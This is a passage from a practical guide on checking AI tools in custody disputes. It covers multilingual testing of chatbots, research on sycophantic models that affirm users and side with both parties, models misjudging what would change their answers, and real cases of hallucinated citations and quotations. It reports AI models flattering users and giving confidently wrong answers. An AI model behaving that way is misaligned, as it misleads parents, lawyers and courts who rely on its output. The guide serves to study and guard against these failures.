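If a family uses more than one language, the evaluator can also test the tool in each one. Chang and colleagues sent their scripted request in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five systems together declined in 76% of replies in Hebrew, 70% in English, 36% in Hindi and 20% in Chinese.

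The amount of training text in a language doesn't explain the pattern. Chinese is one of the best-represented languages in training data but had the lowest rate, while Catalan, with much less text, had 61%. Systems from developers outside the English-speaking world did worst in their developers' own languages. DeepSeek declined the letter in 84% of English replies and 2% of Chinese ones. Chang and colleagues can't tell whether weaker safety training in those languages is the cause.

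The partner's excuse also affected the replies in some languages. In Hindi, the five systems identified his behaviour as control in 83% of replies when he said he wanted to protect her, but in only 40% when he said a former partner had cheated on him. In Russian, the rate stayed between 83% and 86% whatever he said. A custody evaluator could test her own tool by removing the father's explanation for his messages and seeing whether the assessment changes.

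These results all come from a single scenario, and the researchers did not ask about custody. The results are a reason to test a tool in the family's own language, but they don't show how it will handle a long file.

Advice to victims can fail in other ways too. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested four models on questions from survivors of abuse carried out through phones and other devices. Experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% left out critical safety warnings. If a client has followed a chatbot's advice about a tracked phone, her lawyer should therefore ask her exactly what she did.

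### Asking from each parent's side

Model outputs tend to match the views of whoever is asking, so the evaluator should give the tool the same file in three separate sessions, once as Anna's lawyer, once as Emre's lawyer and once as a neutral evaluator. If the tool recommends three nights with Emre for Anna's lawyer, seven for Emre's lawyer and five for the evaluator, the recommendation varies by up to four nights depending on who is asking. As with the religion test, she should repeat each version.

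*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user mentioned manipulation or deception. After talking briefly with such a model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Parents who consult a chatbot during a custody dispute may therefore arrive at mediation with firmer positions.

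*ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a set of measures for this kind of agreement. Klem and Peters (2026) adapted them in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* to run the two-sided test on a large scale. They used 1,000 conflicts from an online forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, with one version of each conflict told by each party. They asked four models for a verdict on each version and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not at fault.

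The results depended on how the researchers accessed the model. DeepSeek sided with both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through its programming interface, which developers use, but in 43.0% through its ordinary chat window. ChatGPT's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat window. An evaluator should therefore run the test in the product she uses, since a supplier may have tested the same model through a different interface.

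A model that sides with both parties is not always flattering them. The models had to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault", with no neutral option, so a model could clear both people because both had behaved reasonably. Custody disputes often involve two decent parents, so a question about parenting time or a specific allegation is a better test than one about blame.

The evaluator should compare the recommendations and give less attention to their tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can validate a user's feelings without changing its underlying judgment. If Anna's lawyer and Emre's lawyer both get sympathetic replies that recommend five nights, the sympathy has done little harm.

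Matching answers don't show that the tool is fair, however. It could undervalue the grandmother's care in exactly the same way for both lawyers.

### Asking what would reverse the answer

The evaluator can also ask the tool which single fact would change its recommendation. Suppose it answers that Emre should have more time if Leyla's reluctance on Fridays has a practical cause. The evaluator asks Leyla, who explains that she misses her swimming class. The evaluator adds this to the file, opens a new session and asks for a recommendation again. If the recommended number of nights stays the same, the tool was wrong about what would change its recommendation.

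Such mistakes are common. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) describes a model that had to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to its new problem was 22. The researchers found that in many cases the models' changes did not produce the intended answer.

The new session matters because the earlier answer can influence the next one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) calls independent evaluation essential for this reason. An evaluator who adds the swimming class in the same conversation may get a different recommendation only because the tool has just predicted one.

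An unreliable answer can still be useful. This one prompted the evaluator to ask Leyla about Fridays, a question the evaluator should have asked anyway.

### Asking someone who knows the community

The evaluator can't learn from any of these tests whether three afternoons a week with a grandmother is ordinary for a family like Emre's, or whether a word in his messages is affectionate or threatening. She needs a person for that. A Turkish speaker could compare the recorded interview with the interpreter's version and mark where the meaning changed.

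Whoever reads the AI output needs to know the subject as well as the language. To check their coding of the AI replies, Chang and colleagues used native speakers who had also worked on gender-based violence. Someone who knows only the community may share its blind spots, such as treating constant phone checks as a sign of devotion.

One reader can't speak for a whole community either, and in a small community the reader may know the family. Before sharing the papers, the evaluator should ask the reader about any connection to the family and get any permission she needs. She should treat the reader's comments as questions to pursue with the parents.

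Some older evidence suggests that people can use this kind of knowledge to correct an algorithm. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions by call screeners who used the Allegheny risk score. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the score could not take into account.

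A smaller gap doesn't show that each decision was right, and these workers were screening calls about possible abuse, not choosing between two parents.

### Computer-generated interpretations of psychological tests

Custody evaluators faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In the early 1960s, the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota began using a computer to interpret the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire. Publishers later sold similar services for many tests, and these can produce several pages of confident prose about a parent without an interview.

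The program adds up the answers on each scale and compares the total with a norm group, the people whose results define what counts as typical. In its simplest form, the standard score is T = 50 + 10 × (parent's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation. The program then looks up the scores in a library of rules and prints the matching paragraphs.

The norm group matters a good deal in custody cases because parents have a strong reason to present themselves well. *Normative Data for the MMPI-2 in Child Custody Litigation* (Bathurst, Gottfried and Gottfried, 1997) found that parents in custody disputes typically scored higher than the general population on the scales that detect defensive answering.

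Suppose Emre scores 18 on such a scale, and suppose the general population averages 14 and custody litigants average 17, both with a standard deviation of 4.

- Compared with the general population: 50 + 10 × (18 − 14) ÷ 4 = 60
- Compared with custody litigants: 50 + 10 × (18 − 17) ÷ 4 = 52.5

A program that uses the general norms may describe Emre as guarded and reluctant to admit faults, although he is close to average for parents in his position. Defensive answers can also lower his scores on the scales that measure psychological problems, so a normal profile is weak evidence that he has none.

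If Emre took the test in Turkish, the evaluator should check that researchers validated the translation and that the norm group included people from his cultural background. If he took it in English, his second language, he may have misunderstood some items.

The psychologist Joseph Matarazzo criticised these reports in a 1986 article whose title called them "all mean and no sigma". The mean is the average, and sigma stands for how much individuals vary around it. A computer-generated paragraph describes what people with a certain profile tend to be like, and Emre may be an exception, so psychologists commonly treat such paragraphs as hypotheses to test against interviews, records and observation. An evaluator who copies them into her report has skipped that work, and the other parent's lawyer can ask about it in court.

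These programs at least follow fixed rules, so the same scores produce the same text, and researchers can study its accuracy. If the evaluator pastes Emre's scores into a chatbot, the wording may change with every attempt, and she may not be able to find out which norm group, if any, the answer is based on.

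## Checking citations, quotations and legal reasoning

People can reasonably disagree about how much weight a grandmother's care deserves, but a cited case either exists or it doesn't. That makes citations one of the easier kinds of AI output to check, at least to begin with. The checks get harder in this order:

1. The authority exists.
2. The quotation is in it.
3. It supports the proposition, meaning the point of law the writer cites it for.
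4. It is still good law in this court.
5. Someone has looked for contrary authority.
6. The reasoning fits the facts of this case.

Lawyers can use the list to check their own drafts, and judges can use it to check the briefs they receive. Evaluators who cite research can check journal articles in much the same way.

### Finding the authority

The reader should look up each citation on an official court website or in a legal publisher's database and open the judgment itself. The name, court, year, volume and page all have to match, because false citations often contain some correct details.

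Two Tennessee lawyers submitted more than 24 fake citations in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a 2026 appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) gives examples. One citation led to two unrelated cases from a different court. A search for another case in the Westlaw database returned a result only because the lawyers' own brief mentioned it. A search result that mentions a case therefore doesn't show that the case exists.

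The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) concerns custody of a dog, but the same mistakes could happen in a child custody case. Torres wanted shared custody, and his former partner, Munoz, opposed him. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article in which a blogger discussed a supposed California Supreme Court case, *Marriage of Twigg*. Munoz cited the case in her declaration, and her lawyer relied on it too, along with a case called *Teegarden*. A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, rejected Torres's request and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer included both cases without verifying them, and the commissioner signed the order.

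Anyone who looked up the *Twigg* citation would have found a criminal case on that page. The *Teegarden* citation was more deceptive because a real case of that name exists. The real case has a different year and volume and concerns financial support for a disabled husband.

When Torres's side finally challenged the cases on appeal, Munoz's lawyer insisted *Twigg* was real. She supplied two more references and a decision date, all false, and later conceded some of her information may have come from AI tools. She also said she had assumed someone had vetted the citations because they were in the lower court's record. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) uses the title phrase to describe how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

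The California Court of Appeal held that a court abuses its discretion if it relies on fictional cases for a material part of its decision. Torres still lost, partly because his own lawyer had drafted the order and not objected to the citations. The court fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. It also recommended that California consider rules on verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft for a judge to sign.

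### Reading what the court decided

To check a quotation, the reader can search the judgment for a few distinctive words. If they are there, she should read the whole paragraph, because the judge may be describing an argument that he goes on to reject.

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), every cited authority was real. A court-appointed lawyer was challenging a drug offender's sentence. One of his staff uploaded the court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which produced a first draft. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours, then filed it. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

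The draft brief contained three invented quotations, which a text search would have exposed. It also misstated two decisions. According to the brief, one court had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's leading role in a crime, but the court had upheld it. In the other case, the court had ruled on a narrow question about how to count participants, and the defendant had conceded the role that the brief described as unproven. The lawyer would have discovered both mistakes by reading the decisions.

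The Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs. The lawyer had never been in trouble in a 40-year career, and he admitted his mistake promptly. He had spent six hours editing the draft, but a lawyer can improve a draft's wording without opening the cases it cites.

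To check whether a case supports a proposition, the reader can write the proposition in one sentence, then look for the paragraph where the court decided that point. She should also note who won and why. A judgment that allowed one mother to take a six-week trip would be little help to the mother's lawyer in the relocation case if she wants to argue that courts usually let a child's main carer move.

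In *D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025), the family appeal mentioned earlier, Lord Justice Baker dealt with the same problem. The mother had used AI to help prepare a 60-page argument that a judge should withdraw for bias. It cited invented cases and real ones that did not support her points. The father's lawyers had to look up and read the cases to find the errors.

The judge had withdrawn about three weeks after the mother's request, without giving reasons or hearing from the father. Baker inferred that the judge had not accepted the claim of bias. The Court of Appeal set the withdrawal aside because the procedure was unfair and the bias claim had no merit, so the false citations did not decide the appeal. Baker accepted that the mother had not meant to mislead anyone and did not penalise her. But he held that every party, with or without a lawyer, must ensure that cited cases are genuine and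 support the point they are cited for.

### Checking that it is still good law here

A case can be real and support the point but no longer be the law, because a higher court has overruled it or the legislature has changed the statute. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that overrule or criticise it. For a statute, they need the version in force on the relevant date.

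In the Indian study by John and colleagues, AI tools misstated current law. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a 2018 change in contract law did not apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that ruling in late 2024. Meta AI presented the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10. In another case, Perplexity invented a seven-day period where the amended law required 30 days' notice. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so a live search does not guarantee that an answer reflects current law.

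The authority must also carry weight in the court that will decide the case. Relocation law varies between American states, and one state's courts do not have to follow another's decisions. Even a decision from the same state may not be citable. The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) is a real opinion about a false citation, but the court did not certify it for publication, and California's rules generally bar parties from citing such opinions. The restriction appears on the first page, but a reader who only confirmed that the case exists might miss it.

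### Looking for contrary authority and comparing the facts

A lawyer can check every authority in an AI memo and still miss an important case that the memo left out. To find such cases, she has to search again for authority that supports the opposite answer. In the relocation case, the mother's lawyer could look for recent decisions in which a court refused a move, and for later cases in which courts declined to follow her main authority.

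In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Judge Watkins of the Georgia Court of Appeals considered a husband's request for legal fees for the appeal. His lawyer's brief cited a statute and a 2009 case, but the court could not find the case. Georgia courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute does not allow fees for appeals. The lawyer would have found this rule by searching for decisions on the statute, even without noticing that the 2009 case was fake.

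The last check is whether the reasoning fits the family's circumstances. Suppose an AI memo relies on a real and current decision that let a mother move to another state with her children. The father in that case saw his children twice a year, but the father in this one has his every other weekend, so they would lose much more time together. The mother's lawyer should list the facts that the earlier court relied on, mark the ones that differ, and consider whether the differences would change the result.

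Legal reasoning can also be flawed when the citations are sound. A memo may state the best interests standard correctly and cite good authority for it, but then apply only the factors that favour the mother, which none of the other checks would catch.

### When a false authority reaches the order

Judges often copy passages from a brief or ask the winning lawyer to draft the order, so a false authority can become part of the court's own decision. This happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*. The wife had moved to Texas after the separation, and the husband served his divorce papers by publishing a notice. The trial court granted the divorce in 2022, and in 2023 the wife asked it to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

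The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, appears to have drafted the order. Watkins made no finding about who had put the cases in the order, and could only speculate that AI had produced the lawyer's later brief.

The hearing had no transcript, so an appeal court would normally presume that the trial judge had followed the law. But the wife rebutted that presumption by showing that both cases were fictitious. The appeal court vacated the order, directed the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. If the judge had looked up the two cases before signing, the wife would probably not have needed to appeal.

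In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a mother asked for a protective order for her son, who she said was being hit by his father. The father's lawyer filed a brief that cited a nonexistent case and misstated the statute. The mother's lawyer quickly pointed out both errors, but the judge copied the passage containing them into her ruling almost word for word, including a missing space.

A judge could have caught the false case by looking it up. The citation was also suspect because it gave the year as 2005 for a series of law reports that began in 2016. Reading the statute would have revealed the other error. The statute lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which is enough, but the ruling required a fear of imminent serious injury in every case.

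About 17 months after the original ruling, the California Court of Appeal reversed it and sent the case to a different trial judge. The case shows that pointing out a false citation may not be enough to keep it out of an order. The opinion does not mention AI, so it isn't evidence of an AI error.

### Why people skip the harder checks

Lawyers may come to think that verification only means making sure a case exists, because that check is easy and invented cases attract the most publicity. Looking up a case takes about a minute and gives a yes or no answer. Reading it takes longer, a search for contrary authority has no obvious end, and comparing its facts with those of the current case calls for legal judgment.

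In the Georgia appeal, seven of the 15 citations in the lawyer's brief were to cases that did not exist, and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the point they were cited for. Someone who only looked up the case names would have missed those four, and would have found nothing wrong in *Farris*.

Readers can also become less careful when an AI output passes an easy check. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one. A lawyer who finds that a cited case is real may likewise relax before she has read it.

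If each judgment takes 20 minutes to read, reading the 15 authorities in a brief takes five hours, while looking up their names takes about 15 minutes. Lawyers can't read only the main cases. In the dog custody case, the California Court of Appeal repeated an earlier ruling that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing, so the best way to save time is to cite fewer cases.

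### Why a second AI tool is not an independent check

Asking another chatbot whether a case is real is an unreliable check, because language models learn from much of the same text and tend to treat the same things as plausible. They may also retrieve the same false web page, such as the Reddit article about *Twigg*.

A second tool that accepts 10% of false citations in general may well accept more than 10 out of 100 in an AI draft, because a similar model has already generated those citations as plausible text. It would accept about 10 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first tool's.

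A correction prepared with AI can also go wrong. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a lawyer who cited nonexistent cases and then filed an AI-assisted "Notice of Correction". The court found that the notice repeated the same kind of verification failure.

AI is no more reliable at judging legal reasoning. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the exam for a Polish tribunal that decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. The researchers also had AI grade the written answers, and its assessments often differed from those of the official examiners. Earlier studies they review found that AI graders tend to favour long answers and AI-written text. The models date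 from 2025, and newer ones may grade better.

An independent check needs a different kind of evidence, such as a court's website or software that searches a judgment for the exact words of a quotation. AI can still help a lawyer find cases, as long as she reads them herself.

### How often the tools are wrong

The best-known test of commercial legal research tools, published by Magesh and others in 2025, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, as Karp and colleagues report. These rates disproved claims that such tools were "hallucination-free", but the products tested are now old, so the rates don't show how often current ones are wrong. *Farris* shows that a newer tool from a major publisher can still invent quotations, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

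The newer measurements by John and colleagues are from early 2026 and cover general assistants rather than legal research tools. The full results list each assistant's high-confidence errors beside its total right and wrong answers.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 (6.7%) | 9 (15.0%) | 19 (31.7%) |
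| Right answers on the amended law, out of 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The percentages are shares of all 60 answers. Meta AI's result looks even worse as a share of its wrong answers, because it gave all 19 of them a confidence score of 9 or 10. The assistants were instructed to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised the scores.

John and colleagues suggest that the assistants did badly on the amended law because older judgments outnumber newer ones in the training data. The evidence for this is weak, because each assistant got only one more answer right on ten questions about damages and contract terms, where the law was mostly settled. The study scored verdicts, so its figures don't measure how often the assistants gave false citations.

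Even if only 2% of a tool's citations are false, and the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 33% chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.98²⁰). A firm can estimate the rate for the tool it uses by checking every citation the tool produces for a while. If the first 60 are all sound, the true rate is probably below 5%, but a rate in that range could still put a false citation in many briefs.

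Counts of court cases don't give an error rate either. According to the Fifth Circuit, another US federal appeals court, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin tracks court orders about AI-hallucinated content. It can't include false citations that nobody noticed, and it doesn't show how many AI-assisted filings were sound. A rising total could mean that lawyers are making more mistakes, that more of them are using AI, or that judges are getting better at spotting errors. The Fifth Circuit thinks the problem is growing and "shows no sign of abating".

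John and colleagues also surveyed a convenience sample of 380 Indian law students, so the results may not represent law students in general. About 79% had come across a fake citation from an AI tool. Students who had seen several fakes rated how often they verified citations by hand at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. The researchers suggest that a bad experience may teach students to check, but students who check more will also find more fakes, which would produce the same pattern.

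Most of the students (71.1%) had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Although 81.6% knew that citing an invented case could lead to contempt of court, 52.6% said they only sometimes cross-checked what an AI tool gave them.

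## Questioning an AI-assisted report in court

A custody evaluator who uses AI can check its output against her own notes and recordings. The parents' lawyers and the judge usually receive only the finished report, which may not mention AI at all. They have to work back from its conclusions to the evidence:

1. Find out whether anyone used AI, and for which tasks.
2. Obtain the prompts, outputs, tool version, notes and recordings.
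3. Trace each conclusion to an interview, a test or a record.
4. Ask the evaluator to justify the conclusion without the tool.
5. Test other explanations of the same facts.
6. Argue that the judge should exclude the report or give it less weight.

The steps draw on court decisions about expert evidence and on older advice about reading custody evaluations. They also work for other experts' reports and for documents the opposing party prepared with AI.

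### Faults that custody evaluations already had

*Recognizing and avoiding bias to improve child custody evaluations* discusses 50 evaluations that lawyers sent to its author for review. Common problems included selecting data that supported one side, settling disputed facts without a reasonable basis, and presenting speculation as expert opinion. Within each report, the errors almost always favoured one parent. Lawyers probably sought reviews of reports they already disliked, so the sample can't show how common these faults are.

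In one case, both parents scored the same on the MMPI-2 scales that detect defensive answering. The evaluator concluded that the father had trouble seeing the world logically, but drew no such conclusion about the mother. In another case, the evaluator had recordings of a father berating his children but left them out of the report.

According to the article, the cause is confirmation bias. An evaluator forms an impression early, then looks for and remembers the facts that fit it. A language model that tends to agree with its user can make this easier by quickly supplying a page of genuine quotations that fit the impression. The article argues that a set of facts favoring one parent is generally not enough, because a custody file contains so much material that an evaluator can find support for either parent.

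The National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges, an American organisation, publishes a guide to help judges read evaluations critically. Dalton, Drozd and Wong, in *Navigating Custody & Visitation Evaluations in Cases with Domestic Violence*, provide bench cards, which are short checklists for use during a case. They wrote the guide some two decades ago, but many of the questions on the card about reading a report suit AI output well:

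- Does the report identify the source of each piece of information?
- Does it say which information is second-hand?
- Does it separate facts from the evaluator's interpretation of them?
- Does it say what information was missing, and why?

The guide tells judges to check for confirmation bias by looking in the report for data that might have led to a different conclusion, and for places where the evaluator could not choose between competing accounts. A report with neither deserves suspicion. But a language model can easily produce a balanced-looking paragraph about each parent, so a judge also needs to read some of the sources.

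### Ask who used AI, and for what

*Kohls v. Ellison* shows how a knowledgeable expert can miss an AI error. To defend a state law banning election deepfakes, Minnesota's attorney general submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation. Hancock had drafted it with help from GPT-4o. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he typed "[cite]" where he meant to add references later, and did not notice when GPT-4o filled the gaps with invented ones. He had intended to cite his own article in one of those places.

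The court's order describes two articles that did not exist and a third attributed to the wrong authors. The attorney general's office contacted Hancock after the other side alleged that his declaration contained fabricated material. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge scolds state over AI errors in 'deepfakes' lawsuit* (2025) reports that Hancock stood by his substantive points, but the judge still refused to consider the declaration.

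Lawyers in federal court must make a reasonable inquiry before they file a document. According to Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, an online case summary, the judge held that this inquiry may now include asking expert witnesses whether they used AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) advises lawyers to review their own experts' reports carefully before submitting them.

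The lawyer should ask separately about each task for which the evaluator might have used AI: transcribing interviews, translating messages, summarising records, interpreting tests, finding research, and drafting text or recommendations. "Did you use AI?" is too vague, because an evaluator who thinks of her transcription tool as a dictation machine may answer no.

A reviewer who criticizes a custody evaluation may also have used AI. In *Training AI in Professional Practice*, Childress, a psychologist who reviews custody evaluations and is strongly critical of them, describes using ChatGPT to look for gaps in evaluators' qualifications. If a parent relies on a review like this, the other parent's lawyer should ask the reviewer the same questions they would ask an evaluator who used AI.

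### Obtain the record behind the report

The lawyer should ask for:

- every prompt and the complete output, including answers the evaluator didn't use
- the name and version of the tool, its settings and the dates of use
- a list of the files she uploaded
- her drafts and her own interview notes
- the audio behind any AI transcript

A lawyer should request the chat history early, before anyone deletes it. If a parent submits a chatbot's analysis of the family's messages, she should ask for the whole conversation, since a screenshot of the last answer doesn't show the questions that led to it.

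In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust case, an expert witness had no such record. A beneficiary complained that a trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas for too long. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the proceeds of an earlier sale would have earned in an investment fund, and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations. He could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had used or explain how it worked.

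The judge tried a similar calculation himself, asking Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. They differ by only about 0.3%, but the calculation should have a single answer. A lawyer therefore can't reconstruct what an expert saw by asking the tool again later, particularly if the question was about a parent's character.

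It is unclear how much of this record a court will order an expert to hand over. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that only a few American courts have considered which of an expert's prompts and AI-related work can enter the court record. In a custody case, the judge can avoid much of the dispute over disclosure when she appoints the evaluator. Dalton and colleagues recommend that the appointment order define the evaluator's task and obligations. The judge could also use the order to require the evaluator to disclose each use of AI and keep the prompts, outputs and recordings.

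Disclosing AI records can also endanger a child or parent. The guide tells evaluators to avoid quoting children directly, because a parent may punish a child for what she said. An evaluator may follow this advice in her report but leave the child's exact words in a prompt or transcript, perhaps with the mother's confidential address. Before either parent receives the AI records, the judge should therefore decide who may see them and what the evaluator must remove.

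### Trace each conclusion to its evidence

The lawyer can ask for the evidence behind each of the most important conclusions. Suppose the evaluator in the relocation case writes that the mother "shows signs of clinical depression". The lawyer asks where that comes from, and the evaluator points to an AI summary that describes the mother as depressed. The interview notes record only that she slumped in her chair and spoke very quietly.

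Dalton and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish observation from expert opinion. Any responsible professional can report that a parent slumped in a chair, but concluding that the parent seems clinically depressed requires mental health expertise. In this case the AI tool turned the observation into a diagnosis, so the evaluator must show that she made the diagnosis herself and had enough evidence for it.

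One AI error can pass from document to document, so the lawyer should trace each source back to a recording, an original record or a person who witnessed the event. The earlier checks for missing documents and cultural misunderstandings may reveal other gaps.

### Ask for the reasons without the tool

The evaluator should be able to explain her recommendation from memory and her own notes, using facts about this family. If she can only repeat the report's general phrases about stability and cooperation, she may not have reached the recommendation herself.

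A good explanation doesn't prove that the evaluator reached her view independently. She may have learned the reasons from the AI output and come to believe them. A dated note of her provisional view, made before she used the tool, is better evidence. It also lets the lawyer see which opinions changed after she saw the output, and ask why.

Hancock's case also shows the limits of this step. He knew his subject and could defend his points without GPT-4o, but the invented references damaged his credibility. An evaluator who can justify her recommendation must still correct any false statement in the report.

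### Test other explanations

*Recognizing and avoiding bias* recommends a method that Heuer designed for testing competing explanations. The evaluator lists the possible explanations, sets out the evidence for and against each in a table, and concentrates on trying to disprove them. In the relocation case, she might compare three reasons for the mother's wish to move:

| Evidence | To escape the father's control | To keep him from the children | To get help from her family |
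|---|---|---|---|
| She has applied for jobs near her sister | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| She wants the court to keep her new address secret | Fits | Fits | Does not explain it |
| She has offered him most of the summer holidays | Possible | Counts against | Fits |

The job applications fit all three explanations, so they don't help the evaluator choose among them. If the evaluator had asked an AI tool for evidence that the mother wanted to keep the children from their father, the tool might have returned the first two rows and left out the third. That answer would be misleading even though both facts were accurate.

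The lawyer can ask to see such a table or build one during questioning. She should include the explanation that hurts her client, because the other side will raise it anyway. The article also recommends a "premortem", in which the evaluator assumes her conclusion is wrong and tries to work out why. An AI tool can suggest explanations for the table, but the evaluator has to check the evidence for each one herself.

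### Ten questions for an evaluator

| Question | Reason for asking | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which software transcribed, translated, summarised, scored or drafted anything for this report? | An evaluator may not think of some tools as AI | "Only for admin", with no list of tasks |
| What did you upload, and what exactly did you ask? | A one-sided file or question can produce a one-sided answer | She can't recall the prompt and kept no copy |
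| Which version did you use, when, and how many times did you ask? | Answers can change between versions and attempts | She kept one answer and can't say how many she discarded |
| What did you think before you saw the output, and where did you write it down? | An earlier note helps to show that the opinion is her own | "I already thought so", with no note |
| Which interview, test or record supports this sentence? | The evidence must come from outside the tool | She cites the AI summary |
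| Have you listened to this part of the recording? | One wrong word can reverse what a parent said | "The transcripts are usually accurate" |
| What did you correct or reject in the output? | The answer shows what her review involved | She changed only the style |
| What is the best evidence against your conclusion? | Evaluators sometimes leave out data that doesn't fit | "Everything pointed the same way" |
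| What research shows that this tool is reliable for this task and for families like this one? | A popular tool may still be inaccurate | "Everyone in my field uses it" |
| Without the output, why do you recommend this arrangement? | The court appointed her to give her own opinion | She gives general phrases and no facts about the family |

A weak answer from an evaluator is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the recommendation is wrong. An honest evaluator may forget a prompt she typed eight months ago. Records can also contradict answers that were good and confidently given, so the lawyer should get the records before the hearing and check at least a few answers against them.

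### What the judge must decide

The judge has to decide whether the opinion is the evaluator's own, whether her method is reliable, and whether the parties can examine it properly. The best-known American decision on these issues is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016), a criminal case about the COMPAS risk score.

**Can the parties examine the tool?** The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included COMPAS scores that labelled him high risk. The developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it weighed each factor. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

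The court disagreed. Loomis could see the scores and check the 21 listed questions and answers about his criminal history, and he could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. He could therefore correct a false input, such as a miscounted arrest, but he could not show that the formula gave an accurate input too much weight.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include written warnings that:

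- the developer has kept the weighting of factors secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups and can't identify a particular high-risk person
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and developers must keep updating such tools as populations change
- the tool was meant for corrections staff, who manage treatment and supervision, and not for sentencing

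A custody judge could require similar warnings about any risk score in an evaluation. She would learn from them why a score might be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the father in her case. The warning about groups is particularly relevant to custody. As the Wisconsin court noted, someone who has never committed a violent offence can still score high for violence because he is young and unemployed and has a history of failed supervision.

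**Is the opinion the expert's own?** Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately in *State v. Loomis* to say that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. Loomis's sentencing judge cited the risk assessment when he ruled out probation. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but nobody can check, because he didn't record a decision before seeing the score. A custody judge who asks whether an evaluator would have reached the same opinion without the AI will face the same difficulty, unless the evaluator kept notes from before seeing its output.

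**Is the method reliable?** Justice Abrahamson thought judges should discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted that her court did not understand COMPAS well. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe, its supplier. A family judge who can't get a clear explanation from the evaluator could ask the supplier for one and let both parents challenge it.

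The court in *Loomis* did not decide whether COMPAS would be admissible at a trial, because the rules of evidence did not apply at sentencing. Dalton and colleagues point out that a custody evaluation is evidence, so unless both sides agree to admit it, the judge must decide whether it is admissible.

### Excluding the report or giving it less weight

American courts mostly use one of two tests for expert evidence. Under the *Frye* test, the method must be generally accepted in its field. Under the *Daubert* test, the judge also considers whether researchers have tested and published the method and how often it is wrong.

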